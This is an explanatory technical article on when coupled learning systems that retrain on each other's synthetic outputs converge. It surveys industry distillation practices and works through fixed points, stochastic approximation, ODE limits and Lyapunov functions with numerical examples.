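# Convergence guarantees for learning systems that retrain on each other's outputs

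## What it means for learning systems to retrain on each other's outputs

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers to fit a body of data. People once produced nearly all of that data, but developers now also train each new version on text and pictures that other models generated. If model A's next version depends on what model B produced, and B's next version depends on what A produced, the two form a coupled system, which may never settle however often the models are retrained. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that gives conditions under which the system does settle. Some guarantees also establish where it settles and how quickly.

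### Who trains on whose outputs

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the largest language model in its Nemotron 3 family, lists models from five other developers as sources of training text. NVIDIA's engineers used Alibaba's Qwen3 to generate 5.4 million summaries of court cases, as well as questions about facts in Wikipedia. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate about 370,000 sessions of work at a computer terminal, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 to demonstrate difficult web searches, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to produce research sessions and worked answers. When the engineers added the Qwen-generated fact questions to the last 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a smaller model's training, its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a factual test, rose from 40 to 50 percent.

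Outputs can also pass through a chain of models. NVIDIA released a synthetic dataset that it had built with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model later trained on that dataset. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset takes on obligations from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

Training one model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers routinely do it with their own models, and sometimes with a rival's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is the accuser's own account. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly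 half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The theory of coupled retraining assumes a training set that follows another model's current version in this way, which is much harder to analyze than a fixed archive of old outputs.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found the practice in the open literature. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models. Together with NVIDIA's use of Qwen3, this links one American developer to another through a Chinese one, at least between model families if not between those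 exact versions. A US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American firms building products on Chinese open models, which reuses the models themselves and need not involve training on their outputs.

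Developers were already training models on other models' outputs in 2023 and 2024. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the precedents. Orca's developers fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3's developers relied heavily on text from larger language models. The developers of the image generators DALL·E 3 and PixArt-α used a separate model to write better captions for the training pictures.

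Models and datasets now build on more earlier models and datasets than they used to. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies on datasets, websites, benchmarks and other models, some of them nine steps upstream. They also found that Anthropic had inadvertently trained an initial version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had generated, and the new model reproduced them. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of datasets that developers use after the main training run. They worked back from 83 popular datasets to 430, connected by 971 links of inheritance. New general-purpose datasets with no traceable ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, although the search started from datasets that were already popular, so it probably missed some recent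 ones. Common ancestry makes models alike, but it is not feedback, since a dataset frozen in 2023 does not change in response to the models that people train on it.

### How the loop closes

Each of the transfers above runs in one direction. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) argue that the web provides the return path needed for a loop. They reviewed what developers have published about the training data for three model families, Llama, GPT and Phi. The developers of Phi-2 reused the code, Stack Overflow posts and synthetic "textbooks" from Phi-1.5 and added filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a collection called WebText, and GPT-3 on a second version of WebText together with Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia. Meta disclosed only that Llama 2 used a new mix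 of public online data. Vu and colleagues infer that developers commonly keep the old data, scrape new text, and train the next version on a sample from both. The new text contains outputs from whichever models people have been using. One estimate they cite is that up to 40 percent of the text on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated.

Reports on models released after 2023 mostly leave out the training data, and the GPT-4 report gives no information on it, so the routine for current models is extrapolated from older ones. Vu and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that developers might use watermarks to filter out generated text, but watermarks are easy to remove, and the filter works only if competitors share their detectors. The second is that there may be less generated text online than people suppose, and they agree that this needs to be measured. The third is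 that a single provider might dominate, which would reduce the problem to one model training on itself. This looks unlikely, since a single training set, NVIDIA's, already draws on five outside developers.

It is harder to establish how much of a typical training set is synthetic. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the largest category is web-crawl text, which makes up about 49 percent of the first phase of training and 38 percent of the second. That category combines filtered real pages with synthetic ones, so the synthetic share can't be calculated from these figures. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) publishes token counts for every source in a corpus of roughly 27 trillion tokens, and contrasts this with the usual practice of disclosing a single total. Even a full count would miss some of the influence of models, because a page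 that a person wrote but a model selected would count as real. Hong and colleagues treat generating, labelling and filtering data as separate kinds of dependency.

### The terms

A *learner* is any model whose parameters its developers repeatedly update from data. Learners are *coupled* when their training data depend on each other's current parameters. The *retraining map*, G, takes the combined list of all the learners' parameters to the list one round later. In each round, the learners generate outputs, and the developers mix these with real data and train the learners on the mixture. Wei and colleagues define such a map for any number of generative models, refitting each model every round to its own real data plus a weighted mixture of the models' outputs. Under *full retraining*, each round replaces the current parameters with G of those parameters. A *partial update* moves the parameters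 only a fraction of the way there.

The *synthetic share*, s, is the fraction of a learner's training data that models produced. Papers express it in different ways. Wei and colleagues, for example, give real data a weight of 1 and synthetic data a weight of λ, so s = λ/(1+λ), and half the data is synthetic when λ = 1.

A *fixed point* is a set of parameters that retraining leaves unchanged. Nothing in the definition makes it a good solution.

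A *contraction* is a map that shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times its original value, for some constant c below 1. Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any start. After t rounds, the distance to the fixed point is at most cᵗ times the original distance.

Proving that G is a contraction everywhere is seldom possible for realistic models, so most results rest on a weaker, local test. Close to a fixed point, G is almost linear, and a matrix (the Jacobian) describes how a small change in each parameter alters every parameter one round later. The *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among that matrix's eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which small errors multiply each round. If it is below 1, full retraining converges from starting points near the fixed point. If it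 is above 1, some small errors grow. If it is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

### Two learners that each estimate a mean

The smallest coupled system has two learners with one parameter apiece. Learner A estimates a mean, a, and its real data have mean 0. Learner B estimates a mean, b, and its real data have mean 1. The outputs of each learner are numbers scattered around its current estimate. In every round each learner receives a share s of its data from the other's outputs and the rest from its own real data, and the average of the mixture becomes the new estimate. With enough data to make sampling error negligible, the retraining map is

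new a = s·b

new b = (1 − s) + s·a

At a fixed point the new values equal the old ones. Putting a = s·b into the second line gives b = (1 − s) + s²·b, so b = (1 − s)/(1 − s²) = 1/(1 + s) and a = s/(1 + s).

Now measure each estimate by its distance from the fixed point. The error in a after a round is s times the error that b had before it, and the other way round. The matrix has s in its two off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere, its eigenvalues are s and −s, and the spectral radius is s. Because this map is linear everywhere and not just near the fixed point, it is a contraction for every s below 1. With s = 0.5, starting from learners that have so far seen only their own real data:

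| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate | Distance of each from its fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0833 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.0417 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.0208 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Each learner's distance from its limit halves every round, as the theory requires, and the error changes sign each time because the eigenvalue is negative. The learners agree perfectly after one round, so an observer who stopped measuring there would conclude that they had become identical, but after the next round they are half a unit apart. Both learners began exactly right about their own data, but the system converges to a state where each is wrong by a third of a unit.

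A larger share s slows convergence and brings the learners' final estimates closer together. At s = 0.9 they settle at about 0.47 and 0.53, and reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial value takes 66 rounds, compared with 10 at s = 0.5. At s = 1, no real data is left, and A and B swap estimates every round, alternating forever between 0 and 1 and 1 and 0. Any pair of equal estimates is a fixed point in this case, but the system reaches one only if it starts there.

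The shares can differ. If A takes 0.9 of its data from B, and B takes 0.1 from A, the spectral radius is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3. If B takes nothing from A, as in pure distillation, the spectral radius is zero, and A stops changing one round after B does. A one-way chain of models cannot amplify its own errors round after round, however much data each takes from the one before it, but the downstream models keep changing for as long as the first model's developer keeps releasing new versions.

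### Four things "it converges" can mean

The algebra most directly describes whether the parameters settle, but the distribution of outputs can settle even when the parameters don't. Suppose that learner A stores its estimate as a sum of two numbers, p + q. Retraining determines the sum, but p and q could drift forever in opposite directions without changing A's outputs. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so Wei and colleagues need a tie-breaking rule. When several parameter settings fit equally well, their map picks the one closest to the previous round's. Sampling noise can also keep the parameters from settling. With limited data, the estimates keep changing from round to round, but their distribution can still settle. If each round adds fresh, independent noise of variance v to each estimate, the estimates at s = 0.5 end up scattered around 1/3 and 2/3 with variance v/(1 − s²),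 or 4v/3. Vu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression models, showing that the mean and covariance of the estimates both approach limits when the spectral radius is below 1.

Whether the system settles at a good point is a further question, and the answer depends on what the learners are for. If A is meant to estimate the mean of its own data, coupling makes its estimate worse. If both learners are meant to estimate the mean of a population drawn equally from the two sources, the right answer is 1/2, and coupling cuts each learner's error from 1/2 to 1/6. If both sets of real data had the same mean, that mean would be the fixed point for any value of s. Wei and colleagues show more generally that the models' separately trained optima usually stop being a fixed point once the models are coupled, but remain one when all the models have the same real data and the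 separately trained models produce the same distribution. Vu and colleagues also assume that a single truth underlies all the learners' data, and in their limit the bias disappears even for a learner whose own data were insufficient to reveal that truth. The favorable and unfavorable results rely on the same kind of convergence condition but differ in what they assume about the real data.

Results with actual language models are mixed. Vu and colleagues coupled two copies of the small model Llama 3.2 1B, one with science questions as its private data and the other with school mathematics, and retrained them for 15 rounds at s = 0.5. The science model's loss (its prediction error) on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, while its loss on science rose slightly, from 2.8 to 2.9. The two models' answers to the science questions also became more alike, with their similarity score rising from 0.73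 to 0.88. The spectral radius does not measure whether this outcome is good.

The strongest claim is that the system settles from every starting point. A contraction guarantees this, as in the two-learner example for every s below 1. The local test guarantees convergence only from starting points near the fixed point. For example, the one-parameter map G(x) = x² has a fixed point at 0, where the spectral radius is 0, the lowest possible value. From 0.9 the iterates run 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and on down to 0, but from 2 they run 4, 16, 256 and keep growing. The stability theorem of Wei and colleagues is also local. It assumes that the fixed point exists and guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of it, but does not specify how wide that neighbourhood is.

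## From noisy retraining to a differential equation

Most of the examples so far used full retraining without noise. A real round of training uses a finite sample, so it only lands near G, and a developer may choose a partial update. Stochastic approximation is the theory of updates like these, which take small noisy steps in a direction that is right on average. Under conditions that mathematicians have refined since 1951, the noise averages out and the parameters follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which is usually much easier to analyze than the random process.

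### Robbins and Monro's method

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a level, such as the dose of a drug, and observes a random response. The average response rises with the level along an unknown curve, and the experimenter wants the level at which the average equals a target. Their rule changes the level after every observation by a step size times the target minus the response. Suppose the experimenter wants the dose to which half of all subjects respond, and the step size is 0.1. The next dose is then 0.05 lower if the subject responds and 0.05 higher if not. At the right dose, these changes are equally likely and cancel on average. At any other dose, the average change is towards the right one.

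With a constant step, the dose would keep fluctuating. Robbins and Monro let the step shrink, for example as 1/t in round t, and proved that the expected squared error then goes to zero from any starting level. They assumed that responses stay within a fixed bound, and wrote that they did not know whether finite variance would be enough. Later versions of the theorem need only finite variance.

### The partial update and its conditions

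For coupled learners, let x(t) be the combined list of all their parameters after t rounds. The partial update is

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)·[G(x(t)) − x(t) + noise]

where a(t) is the step size. With a(t) = 1 this is full retraining plus noise, and with a(t) = 0.1 each round covers a tenth of the distance to G. Shrinking steps have a natural interpretation for the mean-estimating learners of the last section. If a learner keeps every batch of data it has ever received and adds one equal batch per round, its estimate is the plain average of all the batches, and that is the partial update with a(t) = 1/(t+1). Vu and colleagues' inference that developers keep old data and add newly scraped text therefore points towards steps that shrink, though for a neural network the correspondence is only loose.

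Per unit of step size, the parameters move on average by G(x) − x. The ODE limit is the smooth motion with that velocity:

dx/dt = G(x) − x

The velocity is zero exactly where G(x) = x, so the equilibria of the ODE are the fixed points of retraining. The step size can affect whether the system reaches a fixed point and how fast, but not where the fixed points are.

The standard theorem has five conditions. One is that the step sizes must add up to infinity, because their running total is the time elapsed in the ODE, and a finite total would cut that time short. For example, if G sends every starting point straight to the right answer but the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, about 29 percent of the initial error remains forever.

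The squares of the steps must have a finite sum, which limits the noise. Noise of variance σ² contributes a(t)²σ² in round t, and with steps of 1/t these contributions total at most π²σ²/6, or about 1.64σ². *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this condition depends on the noise. If the noise has a finite p-th moment (the average of its size to the power p), the p-th powers of the steps need only have a finite sum. For steps of the form 1/t^ξ, the exponent ξ must then be above 1/p and at most 1. Heavy-tailed noise with finite moments only up to p = 1.5 needs an exponent above 2/3, while noise with every moment finite allows any positive exponent up to 1. Counterexamples in the paper show that the 1/p limit is tight. With steps of 1/√t and finite-variance noise, the average squared error still goes to zero, but in some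 cases large errors keep coming back and no individual run converges.

The noise must average zero given everything that has happened so far (a martingale difference sequence), since a lasting bias would be part of the drift. Its variance may grow with the parameters, but no faster than a constant times 1 + |x|². The drift G(x) − x must be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The parameters must also stay bounded, which is usually the hardest of the five conditions to check in advance.

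### Why the noisy path follows the equation

The proof begins by plotting the random process on the ODE's time scale. It places the parameters after t rounds at time a(0) + … + a(t−1) and joins the points with straight lines. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first thousand rounds cover about 7.5 units of time and the first million only 14.4.

Next, we divide the clock into windows of fixed length T. Later windows contain more rounds, each with a smaller step. The total noise added after round t has variance at most σ² times the sum of the remaining squared steps. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows because the sum of all the squared steps is finite. The noise accumulated within a window therefore tends to zero as the windows get later, with probability 1.

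In each window, the proof compares the random path with an exact solution of the ODE that starts from the same point. The two separate because the path is noisy and its drift is updated only once per round, while the ODE's drift is updated continuously. If these errors add up to at most ε over the window, the Lipschitz condition keeps the gap to at most ε·e^(LT). The factor e^(LT) can be large (about 22,000 when L = 2 and T = 5), but it is fixed, so the gap goes to zero as ε does. The proof uses finite windows because this factor makes the bound useless over an infinite one.

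The last step is to join the windows together. Borkar and Meyn (2000) did this in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* for an ODE with one equilibrium that is stable and attracts every solution. The proof uses a small ball around the equilibrium and, inside it, a smaller ball from which no ODE solution ever leaves the larger one. T is long enough that every solution starting in the bounded region ends its window well inside the smaller ball. Eventually the gap between the random path and the ODE solution is small enough that the path also ends each window in the smaller ball and begins the next one there. From then on, the path stays in, or arbitrarily close to, the larger ball. Since the larger ball can be arbitrarily small, the path converges to the equilibrium.

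### Where the path can end up

Many coupled systems have several fixed points, or none that attracts everything. Benaïm (1999) gave the general result for such systems in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, and Borkar (2026) states it compactly in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*. With probability 1, the path approaches an internally chain transitive set. In such a set, one can travel from any point to any other by following the ODE for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between stretches. A single equilibrium is such a set, and so is a closed loop that solutions of the ODE follow forever. A one-way route from one equilibrium to another is not, because small jumps aren't enough to return against the flow. If the only sets of this kind are isolated fixed points, the learners converge to one of them. If one fixed point is globally stable,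 they converge to it with probability 1. For a fixed point that is only locally stable, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee that the process converges there with positive probability, as long as it always keeps some chance of coming near.

*Learning to Choose with Categories* (2024) gives an example of a loop. It analyzes a chooser who learns to value options from randomly drawn menus, and proves that the valuations almost surely end up circling a periodic orbit. The steps in that model shrink like 1/t, so ODE time grows like the logarithm of the round number. If one circuit takes two units of ODE time, each circuit needs about 7.4 times as many rounds as the one before. An observer who tracked only the change per round would see it fall to zero and might mistake the cycling for convergence.

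An unstable equilibrium is also internally chain transitive, so Benaïm's theorem alone does not rule out the learners settling on one. Pemantle showed in 1990 that noise prevents this. Near an unstable equilibrium, a displacement in an unstable direction grows exponentially in the ODE's time scale, and every round adds a new random displacement. The path could converge there only if later noise exactly cancelled the amplified effect of all the earlier noise, which has probability zero.

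This argument needs noise in the unstable directions, and the usual proofs assume a minimum amount of noise in every direction. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, object that large models rarely satisfy this assumption. The noise from sampling n training examples lies in a space of at most n − 1 dimensions. ImageNet has about a million training images, while a standard vision transformer has over ten million parameters, so millions of directions have no noise. The noise may also vanish where a model fits every example. Qiu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by using a random starting point instead of this assumption. They hold the sequence of random samples fixed and show that the set of starting points from which the system converges to an unstable equilibrium has zero volume. These results cover only unstable equilibria.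 Noise can also drive a system out of a stable one, as the next section discusses.

### Keeping the parameters bounded

Many textbook theorems assume that the parameters stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn found a way to test this by examining how the system behaves far from the origin. They replace the drift h(x) = G(x) − x with h(rx)/r and let r grow, so that constants and local irregularities disappear and only the dominant growth remains. If the origin is a stable, attracting equilibrium of the ODE with this rescaled drift, then the parameters stay bounded with probability 1, given the usual conditions on step sizes, noise and drift.

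G passes the test if its outputs stay within fixed limits for all inputs. G(rx)/r then goes to zero as r grows, so the rescaled equation is dx/dt = −x and every solution decays. For the map G(x) = x² from the previous section, the rescaled drift grows without limit and the test fails. The original ODE, dx/dt = x² − x, is in fact unstable, since a solution that starts at 2 reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time.

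The 2022 paper *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods* describes Borkar and Meyn's theorem as still the only ODE-method result that proves boundedness instead of assuming it, and adds that the theorem requires a single equilibrium. Borkar and Meyn's convergence theorem does require one, but their boundedness theorem does not. The boundedness theorem can therefore be used for coupled learners with several fixed points, and Benaïm's theorem can then be applied.

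The test fails when the fixed points form a continuous line, because the rescaled drift also vanishes along a line and nothing pulls the parameters back to the origin. *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives an example with two coordinates, u and v, where G keeps u unchanged and reverses the sign of v. Every point with v = 0 is a fixed point. If the noise in u is proportional to u, with variance σ²u²/2, the average of u² grows by a factor of 1 + σ²a(t)²/2 in each round, so it stays bounded only if the squared steps have a finite sum. The mean-estimating learners with no real data (s = 1) also have a line of fixed points. Small partial updates bring them into agreement, after which their common estimate moves at random. It converges to an arbitrary value if the squared steps have a finite sum, but keeps moving forever if the steps are constant.

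### Constant steps and shrinking steps

A developer who uses the same step size in every round gives up exact convergence in return for speed. Borkar and Meyn proved that with a small constant step a, and an ODE that approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast, the mean squared error eventually falls below a constant times a. Their simplest example is a learner whose G always returns the right answer, plus noise of variance σ². The long-run variance is then aσ²/(2 − a). For σ² = 1:

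| Constant step | Rounds to cut the starting error a thousandfold | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 0.0050 |

The noise in a real system usually varies with the parameters, which makes the long-run scatter harder to describe. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows that this variation has little effect when steps are small. Replacing the noise with the noise at the fixed point changes the scaled long-run distribution by at most the order of √a in Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other).

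Shrinking steps remove the scatter but can be very slow. If the two mean-estimating learners at s = 0.5 have no noise and both start too high by the same amount, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on take about 318,000 rounds to cut the error a thousandfold, compared with 10 for full retraining. Larger steps that shrink at the same rate, 4/4, 4/5, 4/6 and so on, need only 75 rounds. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gives a more general result for two coupled learners with noise. The mean squared error falls like 1/k after k rounds when both learners use steps of order 1/k, provided the constants are large enough for the strength of the contraction and one learner's steps are smaller than the other's by a sufficient fixed ratio. Steps whose ratio goes to zero need the separate theory in the section on learners that update at different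 speeds.

### Data with memory and learners on different schedules

The zero-mean noise condition suits a learner that draws fresh, independent data every round. Text scraped from the web is not independent from year to year, because most of last year's pages are still there. Probabilists model this dependence as Markov noise, in which the distribution of the next data depends on the current data and the current parameters. Borkar explains that the ODE still applies, but its drift at x becomes an average over the distribution the data would approach in the long run if the parameters stayed at x.

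Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) extended the boundedness test to this setting in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*. Some earlier extensions required the rescaled drift to behave well for every possible state of the data, but this one requires it only on average. When the update is linear in the parameters, the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix must have negative real parts, but the matrix for any particular piece of data may be unstable.

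Borkar's own paper extends this to data that depend on the entire past. If the data are stationary, the process behaves like one with Markov noise plus an error that fades. But the data may also settle early into one of several regimes and never leave it. The learners then follow the ODE for that regime, so identical learners can end at different fixed points because of early events. Borkar suggests this as a way of thinking about transformers and continual learning, though only as a sketch.

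Developers also release models on their own schedules and train on whatever version of a rival's model is available. Borkar and Meyn allow for this with an asynchronous version, in which each component of x has its own processor that counts only its own updates and receives the other components after a delay. The system converges to the same point if the delays have a common upper limit, every component updates comparably often, and the step sizes shrink regularly, as 1/(t+1) does. The irregular schedule changes the ODE only by a constant factor that slows it down.

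### Full retraining and small steps can disagree

The spectral radius test from the previous section applies to full retraining. The ODE has a different test, and the two can give opposite answers for the same G. Suppose that A's developer exaggerates whatever B does, while B's developer over-corrects to stay unlike A. Measured from the fixed point, full retraining gives

new a = 1.5·b

new b = −1.5·a

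The mean-estimating learners could never respond this strongly, because each of their responses was a share of the data and so at most 1. Here the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1.5 and −1.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.5i and −1.5i, which both have absolute value 1.5. Each round of full retraining rotates the pair (a, b) by a right angle around the fixed point and multiplies its distance from that point by 1.5, so the learners spiral outward.

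The −x in G(x) − x lowers each eigenvalue by 1, giving −1 ± 1.5i. The real part is negative, so every solution of the ODE spirals inward. With a constant step a, each round multiplies the distance by the absolute value of 1 − a + 1.5ai, whose square is (1 − a)² + 2.25a². This is below 1 exactly when 3.25a² < 2a, or a < 2/3.25 ≈ 0.615.

| Round | Full retraining | Step 0.7 | Step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
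| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 2.41 | 0.16 |

(Distance from the fixed point, without noise.)

In general, convergence near a fixed point requires eigenvalues with absolute value below 1 under full retraining, but only real parts below 1 for the ODE. A number with absolute value below 1 also has real part below 1, so any fixed point that is stable under full retraining is stable for the ODE, but the reverse can fail. A constant step a must be below 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|² for every eigenvalue λ, where Re λ is the real part. This limit shrinks quickly as the responses strengthen. Opposed responses of +3 and −3 need a step below 0.2, and +10 and −10 need one below 0.02. Steps that shrink to zero eventually fall below any such limit, though the errors may grow a good deal first.

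Smaller steps help only with overshooting. If both learners respond with +1.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −1.5. Because the first has a real part above 1, an error that the learners share grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5a in every round, however small a is. Two responses of −1.5 give the same eigenvalues, but in that case the gap between the learners grows. So failing a spectral radius test, such as the one in Wei and colleagues' theorem, can mean two things. If the eigenvalues responsible all have real part below 1, a developer can stabilize the system by moving only part of the way to G each round. If one has real part above 1, the developer has to change G itself. A proof by the ODE method does not guarantee convergence for a developer who jumps all the way to G.

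### When the drift is not Lipschitz

In *Multi-Agent Fact Checking*, Verma, Mohajer and Touri (2025) study a system that meets most of the standard conditions but falls outside the theorem. Several agents, each with an unknown error rate, label a stream of statements as true or false. The fact-checker never receives the right answers, so it estimates each agent's error rate from how the agents agree and disagree. After each statement, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each agent was wrong, then moves that agent's estimate part of the way towards this probability, so every estimate depends on all the others. The estimates stay between 0 and 1, the noise is bounded and averages zero, and the step sizes satisfy the usual two conditions.

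The problem arises when the fact-checker believes that two agents are almost infallible and they contradict each other. Suppose their estimated error rates are 0.001 and 0.0001, and the other agents carry no weight. The fact-checker is about 91 percent sure that the agent with the higher estimate is wrong. Swapping the two estimates changes each by less than 0.001, but lowers the fact-checker's confidence that this same agent is wrong to 9 percent. When the estimates are closer to zero, even smaller changes have the same effect, so no constant L can bound the ratio. If both estimates are exactly zero, the formula becomes zero times infinity.

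Verma and colleagues changed the update to keep the estimates away from such places. They chose a growing sequence of closed regions, in each of which at most one agent's estimate can reach 0 or 1. Whenever an update would leave the current region, the fact-checker resets the estimates to a starting value and switches to the next, larger region. Using a Lyapunov function (explained in the next section), they proved that, with probability 1, resets happen only finitely many times. After the last reset, the fact-checker runs the original rule inside a region where the drift behaves well enough for a modified proof.

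Their theorem shows that the estimates approach a set of equilibria, several of which are bad. The true error rates are one equilibrium. Another is their mirror image, with every error rate p replaced by 1 − p, which produces the same pattern of answers, so no method that uses only the answers could tell the two apart. Setting every estimate to 1/2 is also an equilibrium. With n agents there are 2n more on the boundary, where the fact-checker treats one agent as always right or always wrong and measures the others against it. For example, if three agents have true error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the fact-checker could treat the first as always right and settle on 0, 0.26 and 0.34, because the last two numbers are the rates at which the other agents disagree with the first. Verma and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimates converge only to stable equilibria such as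 the true rates and their mirror image.

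## Lyapunov functions, basins of attraction and escape from them

The ODE limit turns a noisy process into a smooth one, but we still have to show that the smooth one settles, and few nonlinear equations have explicit solutions. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method of 1892 can show this without solving the equation. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path of the system. Because V keeps falling away from the fixed point and can't go below zero, the path has to approach the fixed point.

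### A proof for the two mean-estimating learners

Let x be learner A's error, measured from the fixed point, and y learner B's. The ODE is then

dx/dt = s·y − x

dy/dt = s·x − y

Take V = x² + y², the squared distance from the fixed point. The chain rule gives

dV/dt = 2x(s·y − x) + 2y(s·x − y) = −2(x² + y²) + 4s·xy

Since 2xy ≤ x² + y², we have dV/dt ≤ −2(1 − s)V. The distance therefore halves at least once every 0.69/(1 − s) units of time, which is 1.4 units at s = 0.5 and 6.9 at s = 0.9. At s = 1 the derivative is −2(x − y)², so V stops falling once the two errors are equal, whatever their size.

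This proof covers only the ODE. For the opposed learners of the last section, whose responses are 1.5 and −1.5, the cross terms cancel and dV/dt = −2V, but the learners spiral outward under full retraining.

With noise, V no longer falls in every round, but it can still fall on average. If both learners take a step a of at most 1 and each receives noise of variance σ², the expected value of V after a round is at most (1 − a(1 − s))²V + 2a²σ². For s = 0.5, a = 0.1 and σ² = 1, this bound is 0.9025V + 0.02, so V falls on average whenever it is above about 0.2. This threshold goes to zero as the step size does, like the long-run scatter in the last section.

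### Where Lyapunov functions come from

There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function V. For coupled learners, most known examples come from game theory and control theory. Game theorists treat each learner as a player that adjusts its parameters to raise its own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a point where no player can gain by changing only its own parameters.

In a potential game, when one player changes its action, a single function Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If every player follows the slope of its own payoff, Φ increases, so the gap between Φ and its value at a peak is a Lyapunov function near that peak. The mean-estimating learners have Φ = s·xy − x²/2 − y²/2. Its slope in x is s·y − x, which is A's drift, and its slope in y is B's. The opposed learners have no such Φ, because it would require B's effect on A's drift to equal A's effect on B's,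 and the two differ. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) proves that several common noisy learning rules converge with probability 1 to a connected set of critical points (points where Φ is flat) in potential games whose drift does not point outward far from the center. If Φ has several peaks, different runs can end on different ones.

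Strongly monotone games need no potential. Write v(z) for the joint drift when the combined parameters are z. The game is strongly monotone if, for some α above zero and any two points z and z′,

(v(z′) − v(z))·(z′ − z) ≤ −α|z′ − z|²

If z is the equilibrium, then v is zero there, and the squared distance V from it satisfies dV/dt ≤ −2αV. There can therefore be no second equilibrium. The mean-estimating learners have α = 1 − s, and the opposed learners have α = 1. If G is a contraction with factor c in ordinary distance, then α is at least 1 − c, so V is a Lyapunov function for the ODE of every such contraction. A game that satisfies the inequality only with α = 0 is called monotone. According to *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018), this wider class includes every game with a concave potential, but being monotone does not by itself guarantee convergence.

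Control engineers often find a Lyapunov function for each learner separately, treating the other learners as outside inputs. They then measure each learner's gain, which is the largest error an input can sustain, relative to the size of that input. Suppose the errors x and y of learners A and B follow dx/dt = 3y − x and dy/dt = 0.1x − y. A's function x² falls whenever |x| is more than 3|y|, so A's gain is 3. B's gain is 0.1. The sum x² + y² sometimes rises, for example when x = y, but the weighted sum 0.1x² + 3y² always falls, at a rate of at least 0.9 times its value. Suitable weights exist whenever the product of the two gains is below 1, and here it is 0.3.

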